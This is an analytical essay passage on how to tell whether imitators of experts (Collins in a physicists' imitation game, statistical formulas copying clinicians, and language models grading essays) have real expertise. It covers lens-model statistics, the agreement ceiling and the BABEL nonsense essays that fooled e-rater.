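Collins has himself been the imitator in such a test. He had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, going to their conferences and talking physics with them over meals, but he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), a physicist in the field set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then read the paired answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

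*faking versus making*, a blog post, gives a more dramatic version of Collins's result, in which all but one of the judges take the sociologist for the physicist. That would mean his answers looked more like a physicist's than the physicist's own did. Collins's figures mainly show that the judges couldn't tell the two apart.

Collins explains the result by distinguishing two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language. People acquire it by spending a long time in the field's conversations, and it is enough to understand the work and make reasonable technical judgements about it. He insists that the game was not a hoax, because he understood what he was writing. The judges in an imitation game also know that someone is pretending, and the imitator has to produce nearly all of the effect, whereas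 the victims of a hoax supply much of it themselves, as ELIZA's users did.

So the role of a physicist needs contributory expertise, which Collins lacked. He passed because interactional expertise can cover one part of the role, giving written answers to questions. A 2015 repeat of the game, with eight new questions, suggests that the questions weren't shallow, because Collins added people who knew less than he did. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

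| Who answered | Average total from gravitational-wave physicists | Average total from social scientists outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

When experts marked the answers, people with a general training in physics scored only two points higher than people trained in social science, and Collins came close to the specialists. Everyone scored about the same when the markers came from outside the field. Each group had only two to four people, so the exact totals mean little, but the gap between 25 and 19 is hard to attribute to a shallow test. The outside markers' scores are a reason to be cautious about any study in which laypeople judge whether a machine sounds like an expert.

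Collins also made a mistake in the repeat. He marked the physicists down on why a future detector should go underground, because he thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, when he was closer to the field, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. His knowledge had been real but went out of date once he stopped talking to them regularly.

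Collins goes further in *The New Orthodoxy*. His strong interactional hypothesis is that no test using words alone could distinguish a full expert from someone with full interactional expertise but no contributory expertise. If this is right, no interview could establish that a candidate, human or machine, can do the physics. His evidence includes games in which colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision, though critics dispute how to interpret such games. The hypothesis also depends on what counts as words alone. The eight questions of 2015 asked for explanations, and a judge who had asked for a calculation would have exposed Collins at once.

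*Faking versus making* raises the question of whether machines that learn from text acquire more than interactional expertise, and speculates that mathematics may be an exception because new theorems can follow from what people have already written. A machine that proves a new theorem has contributed to the field in Collins's sense, even if it learned only from reading.

### Tests that separate the explanations

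The most direct way to check a task is to see how a crude program does on it. Jones and Bergen (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, where judges chatted with a person and a machine at once for five minutes and then chose which was human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, won 73% of its games. The crude program, a version of ELIZA, won 23%. The judges could evidently tell a person from a bad imitation, so the test was not one that any program would pass.

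It is less clear what K was. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, although it knew just as much, and GPT-4o won 21%, slightly less than ELIZA. Judges most often gave style of language as their reason, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, and passing it mainly shows that the model can take on a human manner. The time limit may also matter. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) let judges talk to a GPT-4 model for as long as they liked, and only one participant mistook it for the human. But that model was also older, so the extra time may not be the reason.

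Researchers can also remove the part of the input that an expert would need K to interpret. If a model still scores high, the measured task can be done without K. For example, if students can answer the questions in a reading test without seeing the passage, a good score doesn't show that anyone has understood the passage. A model that scores high without the passage may still use it when it has one.

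When a role consists of judging, researchers can find out what the judge fails to notice by submitting nonsense that keeps the surface features of good work. They might shuffle the sentences of a good essay, or fill it with long words that mean nothing together, and submit it for marking. If the marker, human or machine, gives it a high grade, the marker is responding to something other than the argument. A marker who rejects the nonsense may still be unable to tell a sound argument from a plausible bad one.

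Researchers can test whether a reviewer has the relevant knowledge by planting one important mistake in a sound piece of work, such as a wrong step in a proof or a dose ten times too high. This gives them a known answer to check the review against, which they normally lack. Finding the mistake and explaining why it is wrong is good evidence that the reviewer has the knowledge. Missing it is weaker evidence of ignorance, because a reviewer who knows the subject may not have checked. Experts need to take the same test. Otherwise, a model that misses half the errors may look worse than experts who miss more.

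Researchers can change a detail of a case so that it still looks familiar but has a different right answer, as in the apocalypse version of the Monty Hall puzzle. They can also change the names and wording but keep the answer the same. Either kind of alteration can expose a candidate that relies on surface features, provided the candidate hasn't seen it before. If experts fail in the same way, they may be performing a deep role shallowly.

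An outcome measure records whether the work achieves its purpose, such as whether patients recover or a bridge stands, without comparing the machine to experts. It is the best way to find out whether a machine fills the role, because a test of resemblance cannot show that the machine is better than the experts or that neither does any good. It is poor evidence about expert knowledge, because patients may recover through a simple routine that anyone could follow. Many would also have recovered anyway, so researchers need a comparison group that gets no treatment or a different one.

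Comparing experts with novices tests whether performance on a task depends on training. Both groups do the same task, and markers score the results without knowing who produced them. If novices do as well as experts, either the task doesn't need the training or the markers can't see the difference. The 2015 game shows why researchers should vary the markers as well as the candidates. If experts do far better than novices and the machine matches the experts, it probably didn't succeed just because the task was shallow. It may still have found a shortcut that no novice would think of, which researchers can check for by altering the cases.

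## Simple formulas that predict better than the experts they copy

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would break parole. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, then gave each prisoner one point for every factor in his favour and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with 16 points or more offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

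Burgess compared a crude baseline, adding up points, with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists on the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time. When they expected him to break it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's rule, which passed anyone with at least ten points, was right about 86% of the men it passed and 51% of those it failed. It did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

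### Paul Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty comparisons of this kind in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his version, a clinician and a formula use the same facts about a person to choose between a few possible outcomes, such as whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide if left at home. The clinician combines the facts by judgement, and the formula by arithmetic based on past cases. Meehl found that the formula was hardly ever worse and often better. Later research has mostly supported this finding. Recht cites a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, in which formulas were clearly better in 46%, clinicians were clearly better in under 6%, and the two were close in the rest.

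Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from the way researchers score predictions. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will relapse. Anyone who predicts relapse for all of them will be right 70 times. A clinician who predicts relapse for 70 and recovery for 30, without knowing which are which, can expect to be right only 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 times. If predictions are judged only by their average accuracy, people with the same record should get the same prediction, and the best prediction depends only on how often such people relapse.

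This proves that some formula is unbeatable on average, given the same records, but not that Burgess's formula was good. He gave every factor one point, and an experienced psychiatrist might have had a better sense of how much each factor mattered. Psychiatrists and others rarely did better than simple formulas, but this is an empirical finding about people that no theorem guaranteed.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their copies

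In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula built to copy a clinician could beat that clinician. He used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients. For each patient, the psychologists saw a profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire, and rated it on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Roughly half the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, and the others with neurosis, an older term for conditions such as chronic anxiety.

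Meehl had collected this material, and he chose the task because it should have suited the psychologists. They believed that the two conditions differed in the pattern of the whole profile, which a simple sum would miss.

For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that multiplied each of the 11 scores by a weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied.

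| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weights for the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Three scores added, two subtracted | 0.44 |
| Most accurate copy of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Typical copy of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The formulas outperformed the psychologists they copied by only about 0.03 on average, and nobody predicted the diagnoses well. But the result also held for new patients. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 21 of the 29 still predicted better than the psychologists they copied. A separate formula, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, outperformed every psychologist in the study.

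### How a copy can beat its original

A psychologist may rate the same profile differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon because of tiredness, boredom or distraction. These swings have nothing to do with the patient, so they make the ratings less accurate. A formula fitted to hundreds of the psychologist's ratings picks up the psychologist's usual habits and leaves out most of the swings.

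Goldberg made this precise with the lens model, which treats the available facts, or cues, as a lens through which the judge sees the outcome. The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgements and outcomes, is

accuracy of judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is environmental predictability, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, or how closely the judgements follow the judge's own formula.
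- G is the match between the judge's formula and the best formula.
- C measures valid judgement outside the formula. It is the correlation between what the judge's formula fails to explain in the judgements and what the best formula fails to explain in the outcomes.

Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. The judge's formula is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The formula uses no information that the judge lacks, so all of the improvement comes from consistency.

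A judge can make up for inconsistency by knowing things that the formula leaves out. In this example, C would have to be above 0.28 for the judge to beat the formula. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, it was only 0.08. The psychologist saw things in the profiles that the formula missed, which added about 0.05 to accuracy, but inconsistency took away about 0.07. The typical psychologist beat the typical copy in two of the seven groups of patients, by 0.43 to 0.42 in one and by 0.20 to 0.13 in the other, where C was 0.19.

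If inconsistency is the problem, averaging the ratings of many psychologists should also help, because their inconsistencies partly cancel out. The average of all 29 scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula copying one psychologist. Goldberg then made a formula that copied the average, and it scored slightly lower than the average, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so copying had little left to correct.

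### Almost any weights will do

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), found a less flattering explanation for Goldberg's result than the possibility that each formula preserved a psychologist's wisdom and removed the noise. He and a colleague put all the cues on a common scale and kept only the direction of each one, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They then chose the size of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task, and also tried giving every cue the same weight.

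| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
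| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better than both on every task. Different weights often give similar answers. If X and Y are two unrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. The accuracy of Goldberg's copies therefore depended little on how each psychologist weighed the scores, as long as the copies used the right scores and counted each in the right direction.

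Only two of the five tasks tested professionals, and the comparison with the admissions committee in the fourth row rests on 23 students. A study of 43 bank loan officers is a better test of experienced people. They judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years and classified 74% of the firms correctly, against 72% for their copies. Goldberg later rescaled some financial ratios that had very lopsided distributions, and most of the copies then did better than the officers. But Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the officers did better than that.

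Dawes still thought experts were useful. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded what they saw and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own observations did. The doctors could see what mattered in a biopsy but went wrong when they combined their observations into a rating.

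### Knowing much and predicting badly

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, tried to explain why people who know so much can predict so poorly. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, they blame configural rules, in which the importance of one fact depends on another. An admissions officer, for example, might consider only applicants with both good grades and good test scores. Such rules are easier to apply than a weighted sum, and they make better stories. In one case, a woman hallucinated a raven beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem. A psychologist inferred a fantasy in which she died, like Poe's Lenore, or at least left her husband alone.

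Six facts can form 15 pairs, so an expert can nearly always find a combination that seems to explain a particular case. The expert can then go wrong by applying the same combination to other people.

The chapter also reports that in some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students both did better than novices, but the professionals did no better than the graduate students. Similarly, full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs. Training evidently taught something that the tasks required, but many more years of practice added little that the tests could detect.

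### When the imitator is an AI

AI systems that learn from human answers can also outdo the people they copy. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways this can happen.

Goldberg found that a model can predict better than the experts it copies by removing noise. If doctors give varying answers to the same question, a model that always gives their average answer will make smaller errors than the typical doctor. A model can also benefit from specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, but it will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

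A model can also combine what different people know, which Cunningham calls interpolation. Suppose there are three unknown numbers, a, b and c. One person has learned that a + b + c = 10 and a − b + c = 4, which gives b = 3. Another has learned that a + b + c = 10 and a + b − c = 6, which gives c = 2. Neither can work out a − b − c, but a model that learns from both can find that a = 5, so a − b − c = 0.

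Cunningham's fourth mechanism is better prior assumptions. A model whose assumptions favour cycles might find one in centuries of astronomical records even if the astronomers who wrote them had missed it. The fifth is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a good summary or picture without being able to make one, so a model can learn their preferences from their ratings and then search for something they will rate even higher. In one experiment, people preferred such a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time. Cunningham warns that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters valued.

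Imitation can also make a model worse than people. In Cunningham's model, this happens when people write down only part of what they observed, or write confidently about things they don't know.

Removing the noise in experts' judgments makes a model better than the typical expert even if it has learned only a few crude habits, as Goldberg's formulas had. So a model that beats the doctors it learned from may not understand more medicine than they do. Interpolation is better evidence of capability, because the model has to produce a correct answer that none of the people it learned from could have given.

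### The agreement ceiling

Cunningham also points out that many benchmarks treat human answers as correct. On such a benchmark, a model loses marks whenever it is right and the people are wrong. Disagreement among the experts also limits its maximum score.

To find the limit, suppose that two experts rate the same cases. Each rating is the sum of a shared opinion, T, and a personal deviation, E. The deviations are equally large for both experts, and they have nothing to do with T or with each other. If Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation, then

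correlation between the two experts = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

correlation between T and either expert = √Var(T) / √(Var(T) + Var(E))

If two experts' judgments correlate at 0.4, a machine that predicts their shared opinion perfectly will correlate with either of them at √0.4, or about 0.63. This agreement ceiling is the square root of the correlation between the experts. A machine can exceed it only by learning the personal habits of the particular expert it is scored against.

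A machine that agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another would score only 0.4 here. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, its correlation with the shared opinion is 0.4 / 0.63, or about 0.63, the same as a single expert's. Matching one inconsistent person is a modest standard, especially in work such as peer review, where experts often disagree. Researchers can set a harder test by comparing the machine with the average of several experts. With five experts, the ceiling rises to about 0.88.

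A machine that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong, because experts can share a mistake. If they all give too much credit for confident writing, that preference is part of T, and a machine that copies it will score higher. Goldberg could show that his copies were more accurate than the psychologists only because he had the patients' diagnoses. If he had scored the copies by how closely they matched the psychologists, no copy could have scored higher than the psychologist it imitated.

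### What the formulas leave to the expert

In these studies, weighing the evidence was a shallow part of the expert's job, because simple addition did it as well as human judgement or better. But people still had to choose the factors and assess them. Burgess had to suspect that a man's work history mattered, and the formula for Hodgkin's disease relied on doctors who could read a biopsy. The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts should sometimes hand their cases to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could use, but they concede that finding the formula takes expertise. A few experts can choose the factors, and may need to do so only once, but someone has to read the biopsy of every new patient.

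Defenders of experts also object that experts in these contests must judge from a fixed file. Grawitch argues in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail* that the skill of real experts lies in knowing what to ask next and which information is worth gathering. This is a good reason not to judge the whole role by the contests, but it also implies that experts should do better when they can gather their own evidence, which needs testing. Dawes doubts that they do better in student admissions, where he thinks a half-hour interview adds nothing to grades and test scores.

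Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that a formula would miss. A table predicts that Professor Glotz has a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table. Meehl proposed recording how often clinicians are right when they say that a case is special. For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula helps only if the clinician is right in more than half of those cases. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Michigan dropped Goldberg's formula because it made obvious errors. Dropping it made sense only if the staff made fewer errors overall or could reliably pick out the formula's mistakes.

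Averages can hide the value of noticing such facts. If one patient in 200 has the equivalent of a broken leg, a clinician who spots every one of them will raise the overall success rate by at most half a percentage point. Ordinary inconsistency can lower the rate by more than that, so the clinician may be less accurate than the formula overall but still be right about these rare patients when the formula is wrong.

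The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right.

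Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found cues that weren't yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein think nobody can learn to make good long-term political forecasts, because the world is too unpredictable. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor predicted which of his patients would get typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He was often right because he spread the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients.

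Kahneman and Klein say formulas do best where the cues are weak, because a formula uses even a weak cue the same way every time. Formulas also do well where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable and people fail only through lapses of attention. Most of the comparisons in Meehl's tradition involved weak cues. In Goldberg's study, even the best weights reached a correlation of only 0.46. The task may therefore have been shallow partly because the profiles contained little information that deeper knowledge could help interpret. The result doesn't carry over to nurses with sick babies, or even to everything else clinical psychologists do. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be expert in some of their tasks and not in others.

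Some critics replied that a clinician's job is to understand patients more than to predict what they will do. Dawes answered that understanding ought to bring at least some ability to predict. That is fair, but therapists also have to choose a treatment and persuade the patient to continue it, and a correlation with a diagnosis doesn't measure how well they do either. Meehl never proposed replacing clinicians, and he considered them indispensable for open-ended questions.

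Somebody also has to notice when a formula stops working. Recht points out that populations change and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they stop being accurate. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to supervise formulas, but they cite evidence that people become less vigilant once decisions follow a formula.

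## Essay grading: when the grade follows the length

In the 1960s Ellis Page, an American educational researcher, developed Project Essay Grade, a program that used a formula to copy human graders, roughly as Goldberg would soon do with psychologists' ratings. According to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, the program predicted human scores by weighting features a computer could count, such as number of words, sentence length and punctuation. Goldberg could check his formulas against the patients' diagnoses, but essays have no equivalent independent check, so Page had to use human scores both to build his formula and to test it.

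### Trins and proxes

Page knew that nobody cares about punctuation counts for their own sake. In a 1966 article quoted in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), he called the quality of real interest a "trin", from "intrinsic", and the countable stand-in a "prox", which most people now call a "proxy". Good diction, for example, is a trin. Page's computer couldn't tell whether a word was apt, but it could find the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones. Students with good diction probably use more uncommon words, so that proportion is a prox for diction. Page's distinction raises the problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures.

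Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a home library to explain the weakness of proxies. A visitor who sees books along three walls will infer that the owner is well read, and will usually be right, but an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

The best-known successor to Page's program is e-rater, owned by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to American graduate schools. According to Perelman, version 2 measured vocabulary by how rare and how long the words were, and organisation and development by the number of sections (in effect, paragraphs) and their average length. The number of sections multiplied by their average length is the length of the essay.

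In a 2012 competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize, programmers tried to predict human scores on school essays, and researchers still use those essays to test new systems. Perelman made his opinion of the field clear in the title of a 2014 paper, *When "the state of the art" is counting words*. He also mentions that Mark Shermis, a strong supporter of automated scoring, ran the Gettysburg Address through several early programs. The 271-word speech got only 2s and 3s.

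### Nonsense that scored six out of six

A high correlation between length and score doesn't show that a program would reward long nonsense. To test whether one would, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator in 2014. It turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay of long, rare words in more or less grammatical sentences. E-rater gave a 6, the highest score, to an essay containing the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

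The team got high scores from all four scoring programs they could try. For e-rater they paid to use a practice website for the GRE, and Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists the score and the word count of 38 essays. Sorting them by length gives this:

| Length of nonsense essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 900 words | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Over 900 words | 0 | 11 | 15 |

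Among real students, the ones who write more may also think better. That can't be the explanation here, because all 38 essays are equally meaningless. Perelman didn't set the lengths at random, and only five essays are short. He also made the longer ones by interleaving paragraphs from two essays on the same keywords, so they had more paragraphs as well as more words. Even so, it is hard to see what e-rater was rewarding if not bulk. (There was a limit. An essay of 1,071 words got a zero and a notice that it was too long.)

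### The testing company replies

For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, two of whom worked at ETS, generated over 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 real examination questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version gave many of them a 3, but the researchers conceded that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved. On the GRE, a human also scores every essay, and a second human scores it when the first one and e-rater disagree.

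They attribute the high scores to how the program works. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. BABEL essays have no spelling mistakes, plenty of linking phrases, varied sentences and an impressive vocabulary, so the sum comes out high. The sum doesn't take into account that real people almost never write with that combination of features, which makes the essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a second program on the same features to separate BABEL essays from sincere ones, and it sorted 41,260 new essays without a mistake. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations. It flagged 90, and human raters had already given 89 of them a 1 or judged them unscorable.

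ETS could now send such essays to a human. Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that didn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He thought a detector for pure gibberish would almost certainly miss the memorised long words and padded paragraphs that students can produce there. He also noted that on one task, comparing two sources, the newer e-rater still gave almost all the nonsense essays a 5.

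The evidence on milder tricks is mixed. Cahill and colleagues describe an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. In an older study, experts trying to trick e-rater got scores they didn't deserve by repeating the same paragraphs. Perelman also quotes ETS's own researchers, who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise well-written passages that only loosely fit the question.

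Neither side thinks that e-rater can follow an argument, and BABEL shows that it can't, as conclusively as the published script did for ELIZA. Yet Li and colleagues note that programs of this type agreed well with human raters on the kinds of essay their developers had trained them on. So matching raters' scores on sincere essays can't require following an argument. But raters do more than score sincere essays. People easily recognise a BABEL essay as nonsense, and an examination board relies on them to do so, even if nearly all of its candidates are sincere.

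### Measuring agreement on a six-point scale

Researchers who compare essay graders mostly use quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for scores that come in order. Ordinary kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as no better a match than a 1 and a 6. The weighted version penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the human gave i and the machine gave j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine's scores were shuffled among the essays, and K is the number of points on the scale. On a six-point scale, the penalty is 1/25 for missing the human's score by one point, 4/25 for missing by two, and 1 for giving a 6 to an essay the human gave a 1.

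Suppose a human gives three essays 2, 3 and 4, and a machine gives them 3, 3 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 0, an average of 1/3. Pairing each human score with each machine score gives nine pairs, whose squared differences average 1. (The divisor of 25 cancels out.) So κ = 1 − (1/3)/1, or about 0.67.

Kappa is useful because simpler measures of agreement can give high scores to a grader who doesn't read the essays. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) used a sample of 1,000 school essays, of which 79, 267, 372, 210, 62 and 10 received human scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, respectively. A grader who gave every essay a 3 without reading it would match the human score exactly 37% of the time and come within one point 85% of the time, but would have a kappa of 0.

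### A thousand essays and a word count

Those 1,000 essays came from American students in grades 6 to 10, who had to argue a case from sources they had read. Rangel and Davalos gave all the essays to 18 open-weight language models (ones whose parameters anyone can download). Each model got the official scoring rubric and an instruction to act as an expert rater, but no examples of scored essays.

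None of the models reached a kappa of 0.70, the usual minimum for automated scoring in real tests. The highest was 0.604 and the median was 0.481. The models' scores clustered towards the middle of the scale. Essays that humans had given a 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that humans had given a 1 got 2.15. The models' scores were also much less correlated with length than the human scores were. Human scores had a rank correlation with length of 0.73, so ordering the essays by length comes fairly close to ordering them by score. The median correlation for the models was 0.42, and the highest was 0.51.

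Rangel and Davalos then tried a crude baseline that scored each essay only by its word count. They used some of the human-scored essays to learn the word count at which each score should begin. They gave the models the same help and tested every method on the remaining essays.

| Method | Kappa after 25 scored essays | After 100 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
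| Average of the three best models | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Word count alone | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three models plus word count | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

With 100 scored essays, word count alone beat all 18 unadjusted models, and it also beat the best of them when that model was given the same essays. With 400 scored essays, word count passed 0.70, so by the field's own standard, scoring these essays is a shallow task.

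Adding the models to the word count raised kappa from 0.688 to 0.758 and cut the share of essays with an error of two points or more from 6.1% to 3.2%. Another team had found a kappa of 0.745 between human raters on the full collection. The combination can score slightly higher than that without reading essays better than a human, because the highest agreement a model can reach with human grades is above the raters' agreement with one another.

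Rangel and Davalos work through one essay, which shows how much the word count matters in the combined method. In one of their trials with 100 scored essays the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average score from the three models) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

An essay starts at 1 and gains a point for each of five thresholds that s passes: 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. This essay had 610 words, and all three models gave it a 3. The natural logarithm of 610 is about 6.41, so

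s = −6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91 = 3.71

(Rangel and Davalos report 3.68 because of rounding.) That passes three thresholds, so the essay gets a 4, compared with a human score of 5.

If the models had still given the essay a 3, it would have got a 3 at 400 words and a 5 at 900 words. Doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to s, while an extra point from all three models adds only 0.57.

A rule like this can go wrong when the topic changes. When Rangel and Davalos fitted the word-count rule on six essay topics and tested it on the seventh, it averaged 0.67. On essays about car-free cities, the longest in the sample, it fell to 0.49, while the best model with no help scored 0.70.

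Rangel and Davalos also gave the first 50 essays to four of Anthropic's proprietary models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.734, again without any examples, while the best open-weight model scored 0.610 on the same essays. If those figures held for all 1,000 essays, the best models would beat the word count and agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another. But 50 essays are too few to establish that, since the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85, which includes the word count's 0.688. Even a firm 0.748 would be only modest evidence that a model can judge an argument, because a word count does nearly as well on this task.

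### Does length drive the grade?

A correlation of 0.73 is compatible with any of three explanations. A full page may impress raters. Better writers may write more in the time they have, and raters who ignored length would still give them higher scores. Or longer essays may contain more reasons and evidence, which a rubric for argumentative writing ought to reward.

Statistical adjustment also does little to settle whether raters reward length itself. Rangel and Davalos found that length still had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores after they controlled for the median model's score. That would show that raters do reward length if the models measured quality well, but whether the models measure it well is part of the dispute.

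An experiment could test whether length itself raises the grade. An editor would make three new versions of each of a few hundred real essays. The first would be 50% longer but only repeat the essay's points in other words, the second would be equally long but add new evidence, and the third would cut every repetition and keep every point. Each rater would then grade one of the four versions of each essay, chosen at random, without being told about the experiment. If the padded versions beat the originals, length drives the grade. If only the versions with new evidence do, raters are rewarding content, and length comes with it. But padding also makes an essay worse, so if the padded versions score the same as the originals, a reward for length may be cancelling out a penalty for tedium. The trimmed versions matter for this reason.

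Perelman's 38 essays come close to this experiment for e-rater, but they provide no evidence about human raters. In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a team led from Cambridge compared three AI systems' marks with the official marks on psychology essays from three British universities. There were 761 essays, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. The pattern was reversed here. The AI marks rose slightly with length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity, while the human marks were almost unrelated to any of them.

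So human markers don't always give longer essays higher grades, plausibly because length is better evidence of a child's ability than of an undergraduate's. A twelve-year-old who fills two pages has shown some fluency, but nearly every psychology student can do that, and coursework often has a word limit. If so, human markers adjust to the setting, while the models may give length moderate weight in whatever they mark. This is a guess, though, because the two studies used different models and measures.

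The padding experiment is as necessary for language models as it is for people. BABEL's essays probably wouldn't get high grades from a good model, since a system that learned to predict words will assign very low probabilities to sentences about transmitting pendulums to remuneration. Padding is a more realistic danger. Rangel and Davalos cite research from 2023 in which language models acting as judges tended to favour wordier text, though their own 18 models scored long school essays lower than the raters did.

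### When the raters may be wrong

Rangel and Davalos also raise the possibility that the models agree poorly with the raters because the models give less weight to length and so follow the rubric more closely than the raters do. For this reason, they advise against using length to score essays when the result matters, even though it improves agreement.

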